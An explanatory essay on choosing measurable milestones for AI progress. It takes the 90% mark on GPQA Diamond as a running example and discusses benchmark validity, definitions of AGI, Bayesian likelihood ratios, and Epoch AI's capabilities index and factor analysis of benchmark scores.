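# Choosing measurable milestones for AI progress

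## What a milestone is, and what 90% on GPQA measured

In the study of AI progress, a milestone is a checkable event that people name in advance as a sign of progress, such as a test score or a finished piece of work. It stands in for a vaguer question that can't be checked directly, such as whether AI "reasons like a scientist". One example is a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In late 2023, when the questions were new, OpenAI's best model scored 43%. Two years later a Google model passed 90%. The 90% mark is a convenient running example because we can compare what it seemed to mean beforehand with what reaching it established.

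### The questions and the people who answered them

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. One example appears in *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, and in *GPQA*, a documentation page from Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of tests. It gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell the states apart. The solver has to remember that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculate the uncertainty from the lifetime, and find the gap that exceeds it. The formula is in any textbook, but a non-physicist with a browser would still have to know to look for it.

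Other people then attempted each question. The full collection has 448 questions, and Diamond is the subset its authors considered best. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they kept a question for Diamond if both experts answered it correctly and most non-experts did not. Vals AI is more exact about the second condition, saying that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. The expert condition mainly helps catch errors in the answer key, since agreement between specialists is some evidence that the key is correct and the wording is clear. The non-expert condition selects for difficulty. Some faulty questions still got through.

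GPQA is almost always reported with two human scores, 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by Artificial Analysis, applies both to the 198 Diamond questions. But according to Vals AI, no more than one in three non-experts solved any given Diamond question. If so, non-experts averaged at most 33.3% on Diamond, and the 34% figure cannot be right for that set. The 65% figure is also implausible for Diamond, because the authors chose questions that the experts who checked them had answered correctly. Both figures most likely describe the larger pool from which the authors picked Diamond.

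Diamond has a better human baseline (the score of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress reprinted as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Inspect Evals lists 69.7% and credits the original GPQA paper, but the number is so close to OpenAI's that it may well be the same one. OpenAI's experts had the advantage of coming to the questions fresh, whereas the original checkers' answers had helped decide which questions were kept. The baseline is still weak because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts or the time and tools they had.

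### Scores since 2023

To run the test, an evaluator sends the model a question with its four options and asks it to reason and then name a letter. A short program finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. Only the letter is scored, so a lucky guess earns full credit and good reasoning that ends in the wrong letter earns none. The table shows how scores on the Diamond set rose, starting with two results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

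| Release or announcement | Model | Score on Diamond | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | Epoch AI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3 (before release) | 87.7% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The December 2024 figure is OpenAI's own, for a version of o3 that the public could not yet use. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 84.1% when Vals AI tested it. Developers' GPQA figures have generally matched independent tests, though. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight models with its own runs and found that the largest gap was 2.8 points and that none of the differences were statistically significant.

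Gemini 3 Pro appears to be the first model with an independently confirmed score above 90% on GPQA. Google claimed 91.9% in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, and Artificial Analysis, which had early access to the model, followed on 18 November with its own evaluation, *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). Vals AI measured 91.7%, and Inspect Evals measured 92.9% in December. No earlier model in Vals AI's table reaches 90%, and xAI's Grok 4 scored highest, at 87%, among the eight models Epoch AI had tested earlier in 2025.

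GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% was the highest GPQA score that Artificial Analysis listed in October 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, above GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index. The GPQA record may therefore have risen since October, but it cannot have risen much, because GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions.

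These scores depend on the model and, sometimes heavily, on how it is run. GPT-5.1 scored 86.6% in Vals AI's test and 65.2% in Inspect Evals' test, where it answered all 198 questions in about two minutes, probably with little reasoning before each answer.

Raw scores also understate the improvement because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this estimate, which is crude because real test-takers can often rule out an option or two, GPT-4's 33% corresponds to knowing about 11% of the answers, nearly the same as the non-experts, who had web access. A score of 90% corresponds to knowing about 87%. GPT-4 therefore had very little of the ability that GPQA tests, and within two and a half years Gemini 3 Pro had most of it.

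### Why 90% looked like a meaningful line

The main appeal of 90% was that it is well above the human scores. It is about twenty points higher than OpenAI's experts scored, so a model that reached it would clearly beat them, even if the experts had been few or had not tried very hard. Matching experts on the whole set is also harder than it sounds, because the often-quoted 65% came from people answering questions in their own fields. Hardly anyone specializes in genetics, organic chemistry and quantum mechanics at once, so a model that matches that score is more like a small panel of experts than a single person.

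A score of 90% also leaves little room for a weak subject. In September 2024, o1 became the first model to beat OpenAI's experts, scoring 77.3% overall. OpenAI reported that it scored 92.8% in physics but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. To reach 90%, a model can make at most 19 mistakes in the entire set, and one as weak in chemistry as o1 would almost certainly make more.

There was also precedent for treating 90% as the mark of an exam that models had mastered. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, cite scores above 90% on MMLU, an older and broader exam, as a sign that tests were failing to keep pace with the models. Otherwise, 90% is only a round number, since nothing about the questions changes between 89% and 91%.

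A model that reached 90% on GPQA showed that it could recall specialised knowledge in three sciences, reason with it through several steps, and pick the right answer out of four. This ability is useful, but it is a small part of what scientists do. Someone else had chosen each question, made sure that it had an answer, and supplied that answer alongside three wrong ones. The exam did not test whether a model could design an experiment or recognise after a month that a project was heading nowhere. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats GPQA as representative of a familiar kind of benchmark, made up of text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which expert humans can do within several hours. Those features made the exam cheap to run, but they are also why it leaves out so much. When OpenAI announced o1's result, it said the model was more proficient than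 a PhD on some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, and that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

The caution looks justified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The two models in the title top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Their immediate predecessors had scored 93.4% and 96.3% on Diamond. Hong's result does not show that GPQA measured the wrong thing, because the tasks came from only one organisation and were not laboratory science. But it makes it hard to treat a score above 90% as a sign that a model can take over a researcher's job.

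### The terms, and the four kinds of milestone

GPQA illustrates each of the basic terms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems; GPQA Diamond is one. The *threshold* is the score or level at which a milestone counts as reached, here 90%. Together they define the milestone, "a model scores at least 90% on GPQA Diamond", which means at least 179 correct answers. The *target question* is the larger question that the milestone should help answer. For GPQA, it might be whether AI systems can do the reasoning in a research scientist's job. Accuracy on exam questions is then a *proxy*, something people measure because it is easier to measure than the thing they care about. Most arguments over a milestone are about the proxy. There is little doubt that models now exceed 90% on Diamond, but people disagree about what this implies for science.

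Milestones come in four kinds:

- An exam score is the share of questions with known answers that a system gets right.
- A task length is the length of job, in skilled-human working time, that a system can finish at a stated success rate.
- A completed project is a whole piece of work that a system finishes and that a competent judge accepts, such as a solution to an open mathematical problem or, to take a suggestion from Epoch AI, a paper that wins an award at a machine-learning conference.
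- An outcome in the world is a change outside any test, for example a measurable fall in the hours of labour that an industry needs for the same output.

The list runs roughly from what is easy to check to what people care about. Inspect Evals ran Gemini 3 Pro on almost all of GPQA Diamond in 70 minutes. A change in an industry's labour needs may take years to appear, and AI will be only one of its possible causes.

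Which kind of milestone is best depends partly on who will use it. Forecasters need a way to check whether a prediction was right, and people who bet on AI progress need one even more, because the loser has to accept the result. If two people disagree about whether AI will soon "match scientists", that phrase is too vague to settle a bet, but they can bet on whether AI will reach a particular score, reported by a named evaluator, by a named date. A milestone can be somewhat arbitrary and still work for this purpose, although the winner may learn less about how AI compares with scientists than the original argument suggested.

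Developers and governments need more from a milestone when they tie safety measures to it. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) said it could deploy a model only if its risk rating after safety measures was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was "high" or lower. A badly chosen threshold does more harm here than in a forecast, because it can let a dangerous model through or hold back a harmless one. A safety threshold must also be triggered before the danger arrives, whereas a forecaster can wait for the event itself. Legislators have sometimes preferred a cruder proxy that they can check early. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a number that developers can estimate before testing the model.

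## Stating the question the milestone is meant to answer

Someone who asks how fast AI is progressing usually wants to know something more particular, and a milestone that suits one person's question can be useless for another's. "General AI progress" covers at least four target questions:

- Breadth of ability: can a single system handle most of the mental tasks that an educated person can?
- Replacement of workers: can AI do people's jobs so well and cheaply that employers no longer need people for them?
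- Automation of AI research: can AI systems build better AI systems without human researchers?
- Dangerous capability: can a system do some specific harmful thing, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines these kinds of AI separately and points out that some could come before general intelligence and others after it. A system that could engineer a pandemic virus might still be unable to remember what a user told it yesterday. Anyone worried about pandemics would therefore be wrong to wait for a system that matches educated adults in every ability.

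People mean different things by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition that requires systems to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term in the early 2000s, wanted systems that could also learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two forecasters using different definitions could agree about every future event and still give dates for AGI ten years apart.

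Other broad terms have similar problems. Some forecasters prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Suppose this year's systems would transform the economy within ten years if progress then stopped, and next year's would do it in one. The definition doesn't settle which of them is transformative, and the answer depends on laws and firms as well as on the systems. "High-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, is clearer, but it would arrive after most of the events people want warning of.

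It is better to name the specific event that matters for the decision. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, said in 2026 that people who expect AGI to change everything should say which milestone would set off the change, such as fully automated AI research, and why.

### Newman's four criteria

Steve Newman, a software engineer, proposed four criteria for choosing the event in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. A good milestone should:

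- have a clear definition and be easy to evaluate;
- indicate real impact on the economy and society;
- bear directly on the question of interest, rather than on a proxy that is easier to evaluate;
- leave no room for "degenerate solutions", which meet the wording through a fluke or a trick.

A score of 90% on GPQA meets the first criterion very well but the next two badly. Newman argues against proxies mostly from history. People once took chess as a test of reasoning, and then programs won by mechanical search. GPT-4 passed the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that legal practice requires. Chess and exams are narrow and self-contained, which makes them easy to grade but also lets a system succeed by methods that work nowhere else. Newman contrasts them with self-driving cars, where progress on a real-world task had repeatedly fallen short of expectations.

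The criteria are hard to satisfy together. Newman considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could resolve. But AI would soon resolve the requests it could handle and leave the rest, so the score would stay near zero however good the systems became. He thought only two of his proposals met every criterion: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Even the Putnam is doubtful, because its problems are self-contained, much like those on the bar exam.

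Requiring milestones to measure real impact also doesn't suit safety thresholds, which must take effect before the harm occurs. These thresholds have to rely on a proxy, so it matters how much a result on that proxy should change people's beliefs about the risk.

### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do a research scientist's job within three years. Call this "the target is near". She picks a milestone and gives it a deadline one year away. If the target is near, she thinks a system is 95% likely to reach the milestone in time. If it isn't, she still thinks this is 60% likely. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

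Of 1,000 imagined worlds that fit her beliefs, the target is near in 200. A system reaches the milestone by the deadline in 190 of those 200 and in 480 of the other 800. If a system reaches the milestone, she is in one of 670 worlds, and the target is near in 190 of them, or 28%. If the deadline passes without success, she is in one of the remaining 330 worlds, and the target is near in only 10 of them, or 3%.

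The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the target is near ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Success has a ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises the initial odds of 1 to 4 only to about 1 to 2.5. Failure has a ratio of 5/40, or one eighth, which lowers the same initial odds to 1 to 32. An easy milestone is therefore informative mainly when systems fail to reach it. For example, a program that can't learn chess clearly lacks general intelligence, but one that plays superb chess may lack it too, because it may be able to do nothing else.

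With a high bar, success is more informative than failure. If a system had a 30% chance of reaching the milestone with the target near and a 2% chance otherwise, success would raise the estimated probability that the target is near from 20% to 79%, while failure would lower it only to 15%. Failure is also weak evidence without a deadline, since systems may still reach the milestone later.

Most disagreements about a proxy concern one of these inputs, the chance that a system reaches the milestone even though the target is far off. People tend to underestimate this chance because they reason from human beings. A person who passes the bar exam can usually also remember a client's case and notice when an argument has gone wrong, but an AI system may have the first ability without the others. If our forecaster had put this chance at 10% instead of 60%, success would have raised her estimate to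 70% instead of 28%. For GPQA, 60% now looks closer to the truth, since even the top models fell short in Hong's trial of real work.

### From 90% on GPQA to "reasons like a scientist"

*Validity* is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. It is a property of the conclusion rather than the test, so the same 90% can support a modest claim well and a grand one hardly at all. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to GPQA, separating claims about what can be measured directly, such as accuracy on exam questions, from claims about abstract qualities such as reasoning. The table lists the steps from the first kind of claim to the second, and the evidence in its middle three rows follows the paper's analysis.

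| Claim | Evidence needed to get there |
|---|---|
| The model answered at least 179 of these 198 questions correctly | A sound answer key and a properly run test |
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | Good coverage of the three subjects (*content validity*) and similar results on other tests and formats (*external validity*) |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions in general | A match between GPQA scores and results on real graduate exams, or later performance in the sciences (*criterion validity*) |
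| It can reason scientifically | Coverage of the main parts of reasoning, agreement with other measures of reasoning, and a way to rule out mere knowledge or memory (*construct validity*) |
| It reasons like a scientist | Results from scientific work itself, including choosing problems and revising conclusions |

Developers sometimes go straight from the first row to the fourth. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, gives the example of Anthropic's claim that its model Claude has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Salaudeen and colleagues warn that someone could act on the broader claim and replace human workers with unsuitable technology.

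The second row is fairly well supported, because the gap between experts' and non-experts' scores suggests that the questions test expertise, although a set of 198 questions may miss whole topics. The third row has weaker support, because, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, the original GPQA study compared models with experts but did not check whether the scores predicted performance on anything else.

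Knowledge and reasoning are hard to tell apart in the fourth row. The newsletter From the New World argues that GPQA can't be a reasoning test, because what the non-experts lacked was specialised knowledge. This shows that GPQA requires knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough. GPT-5.1 presumably knew the same chemistry in both of its tests, yet it scored 21 points lower when it answered almost at once. Reasoning for longer probably helped, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

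A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents for science this way, using benchmark questions that came with data. The same agent answered each question with the original data, without the data, and with the data reversed so that a different answer became correct. The agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer. Without the data, the benchmark's scoring rule still gave 77% of its credit, so most of that credit can't have been evidence that the agents were using the data. GPQA questions don't come with datasets, but an evaluator could do something similar by altering a quantity in the question.

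Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any fixed dataset can support a claim about a general ability. They examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers had treated as tests of vision and language understanding in general. They argue that a theory of the ability would have guided the choice of tasks in a real test of it, whereas the builders of these datasets seem to have used whatever was easily available. They accept benchmarks for a defined practical job such as transcribing speech, where a researcher can compare the benchmark with the job. Their objection seems to apply to GPQA too, since it is hard to imagine a theory of scientific reasoning whose natural test would be four-option questions in three subjects.

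Researchers lack an account of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to what they can observe, which psychologists call a *nomological network*. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that they need one if they want to keep attributing reasoning to language models. Agreement with other benchmarks can't provide this account by itself. *Position* (2025) points out that if the older tests never measured intelligence, a new test that agrees with them probably doesn't either.

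*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task, so that skill is weak evidence of how well the system would handle an unfamiliar task. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skill. GPQA measures only skill, because a model's score doesn't depend on how much chemistry it needed to read beforehand. This matters a great deal if the question is whether AI could replace scientists, who work on problems that nobody has solved. It matters less if the question is about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous however it acquired the skill.

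### Definitions that join several milestones

Requiring several milestones at once can make up for the weakness of single ones. The forecasting site Metaculus does this in two questions, which ask when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system and when someone will announce the first "general" one. Manifold, another forecasting site, copies the stricter question's conditions in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both Metaculus questions require a single unified system to meet every condition. Metaculus resolves each question as a whole, so the last column is only a rough judgement about whether any system has met each condition separately.

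| Question | Condition | Met by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people in conversation | Unclear |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score probably; training limit probably not |
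| Weakly general | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using under 100 hours of play | Unclear |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Unclear |
| General | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, following written instructions | Probably not |
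| General | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Average yes; every subject probably |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Unclear |

Both questions were still open in July 2026. Extra conditions help if they are much harder for a system that falls short of the target than for one that meets it. But a question with several conditions resolves only when the last one is met. A system could do everything else on the stricter list, and the question would stay open until a robot had built the model car. That may be reasonable for a question about breadth, but it is a poor guide to the automation of AI research, which doesn't depend on a robot's ability to build model cars. Readers who see only the headline can miss this, and some have mistaken Metaculus's forecasts for forecasts of transformative AI.

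The weaker list has one advantage over the stricter one. Its limits on how many SAT exams a system may train on and how long it may play the game come closer to Chollet's idea of learning from limited experience. These limits are also harder to check, because developers train models on enormous collections of web text, which probably contain more than ten SAT exams and which outsiders usually can't inspect.

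Hendrycks and colleagues add up test scores instead of requiring a pass on each test. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

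GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Of the 30 points gained, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points available for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. These results are from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better.

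The breakdown is more useful than the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent, however many points it scores for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

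The total would also be awkward to bet on, because the battery is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and different graders may reach different scores. The battery may not divide up machine abilities correctly, since it is based on a theory of how abilities vary among people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation, so it can be used to answer the question about breadth but not the one about jobs.

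### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a better definition of AGI. The atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project, they write, because nobody could miss the explosion and because it changed the world at once. They do not expect AGI to have an obvious arrival or an immediate effect. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, while firms developed products, retrained workers and reorganised, and they think AI will be similar. If so, an announcement that a company had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

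Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every way of defining AGI fails. A definition based on economic impact measures the world as much as the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. A definition based on humanlike understanding refers to something nobody knows how to observe. Definitions based on test results are easy to check, but they encourage developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

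Forecasters can grant much of this and still want milestones. A milestone can be useful evidence that an upheaval is coming even if it doesn't cause one, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. Waiting for the economic impact would give no warning. Forecasters also don't have to use AGI as the event. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might come to improve itself without limit, and they call for early warning systems in case it does. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, which is a good argument for a milestone about automated AI research.

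The remaining disagreement is about how fast ability turns into impact, and some of it is testable. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations, and that this limits its speed. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks whether systems might get better at carrying over what they learn from areas where data is easy to collect. A milestone that could help decide between these views might require an AI agent to do a job, such as booking a firm's travel, reliably for a year without any training on that job or at that firm.

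## Checking whether a benchmark tracks general capability

A model that scores 90% on GPQA might be more capable in general than one that scores 60%, even if it doesn't reason like a scientist. We can test this without a theory of reasoning by checking whether models that do well on GPQA also do well on other benchmarks. If they do, someone who wants to know which models are generally better can run one benchmark instead of thirty.

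Epoch AI has run this check on the benchmarks in its database. For each pair of benchmarks, it calculated a *rank correlation* across the models with scores on both. This is 1 if the two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others, which left 17 by one of its counts and 15 by another. It sorted these into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other".

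The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's description of its analysis reverses the last two figures, apparently by mistake. A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding benchmark. The individual correlations are rough, because with five models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

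### From many benchmarks to one index

If benchmark results mostly agree, a single number might summarise them. A plain average would be misleading, because models take different tests and a model that took only easy ones would score too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles.

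They start from a simple picture in which a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, except that it stays at 0% while the benchmark is too hard and at 100% once the benchmark is too easy. The changes at either end are probably gradual, so they replace the bent line with an S-shaped *logistic* curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, controls how fast the score rises around that point, and it depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI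 points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

Ho and colleagues estimated capability, difficulty and slope, which nobody observes directly, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program found the values whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. For example, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 were both tested on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a harder mathematics test. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on OTIS Mock AIME but only 10% on FrontierMath, which is harder still, and GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath. These links let the method compare Mistral 7B with GPT-5 even if the two have no test in common.

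The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because the predictions don't depend on them. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each gap the same, and doubling them all while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It also now gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single figure.

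### From an ECI value to a GPQA score

GPQA needs one more step, because Epoch AI corrects multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses before it fits the curve. For GPQA, it subtracts 0.25 from the score and divides the result by 0.75.

Two models that Epoch AI tested are enough for a rough estimate of GPQA's slope and difficulty, using the 2025 index values in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an ECI of 122.2 and scored 33%, or 0.107 after rescaling. Grok 4 had an ECI of 145.9 and scored 87%, or 0.827. Turning the formula round gives

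α(*C* − *D*) = ln(score / (1 − score))

which is −2.13 for GPT-4 and 1.56 for Grok 4. The difference, 3.69, spread over the 23.7 ECI points between the two models, gives a slope of about 0.155. The difficulty is then about 136.

These values can be tested on o3, which played no part in the estimate. Its ECI was 144.2:

1. The gap between capability and difficulty is 144.2 − 136 = 8.2.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.27.
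3. The logistic curve turns 1.27 into an expected score of 0.78.
4. Putting the guesses back gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.78, or about 84%.

Vals AI measured 84.1%, though the estimate's agreement with this figure is partly luck. The same steps give 92% for GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150. That is too high, because the first model to pass 90% appears to have been Gemini 3 Pro, three months later. An estimate from two models can easily be off by a few points, and GPT-5 may also have been weaker on GPQA than on other tests.

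### How well the index predicts other results

An index built from benchmarks is more convincing if it predicts something outside them. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and kept the rest to check it. The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA alone.

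Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for this comparison, and their median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, a line could fit well by chance. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, were a worse predictor than guessing the average. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

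GPQA was a better proxy by this test than most single benchmarks, though not as good as the ECI. The test is fairly easy to pass because time horizons, GPQA scores and the ECI all rose over the same years, so each would predict the others to some extent even if they had nothing else in common. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the ECI, so repeating the comparison with today's version would be partly circular.

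The index also reproduces the scores that went into it reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors had a pattern, which suggests that a single number doesn't capture all the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

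### The second dimension

*Principal component analysis* shows what a single number leaves out when it summarizes models' benchmark scores. The first component is a weighted sum of each model's scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. The second component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. If every benchmark measured the same thing, the first component would account for all the differences between models except noise.

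Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scored high on it did well on most benchmarks. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have exaggerated the agreement between benchmarks.

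The second component gave large positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office tasks or plays the factory-building game *Factorio*, and large negative weights to tests of video and visual physics and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's analyst first read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague then said the pattern matched Claude, and the analyst named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

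The second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities. A forecaster who compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's only on a coding benchmark will tend to overrate Anthropic's general capability, and one who uses only a vision benchmark will tend to underrate it.

### Whether "general capability" is real

A benchmark's high correlation with the ECI does not establish that models have a general ability, or that the ECI and the benchmark measure it. Psychologists have argued about a similar inference since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied Spearman's approach to AI. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, including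 GPQA, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% in tests of people.

Some of that agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any test, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI lists this among the limitations of its correlation study. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, so they are likely to correlate highly with other benchmarks that span many years. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and the ranking of those models might well differ from one benchmark to another.

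Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date by fitting a straight line of score against date for each benchmark and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone explained 72% of the variation in GPQA scores. With the trend removed, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Time therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains. The correction doesn't account for model size. Developers often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one is usually better at everything.

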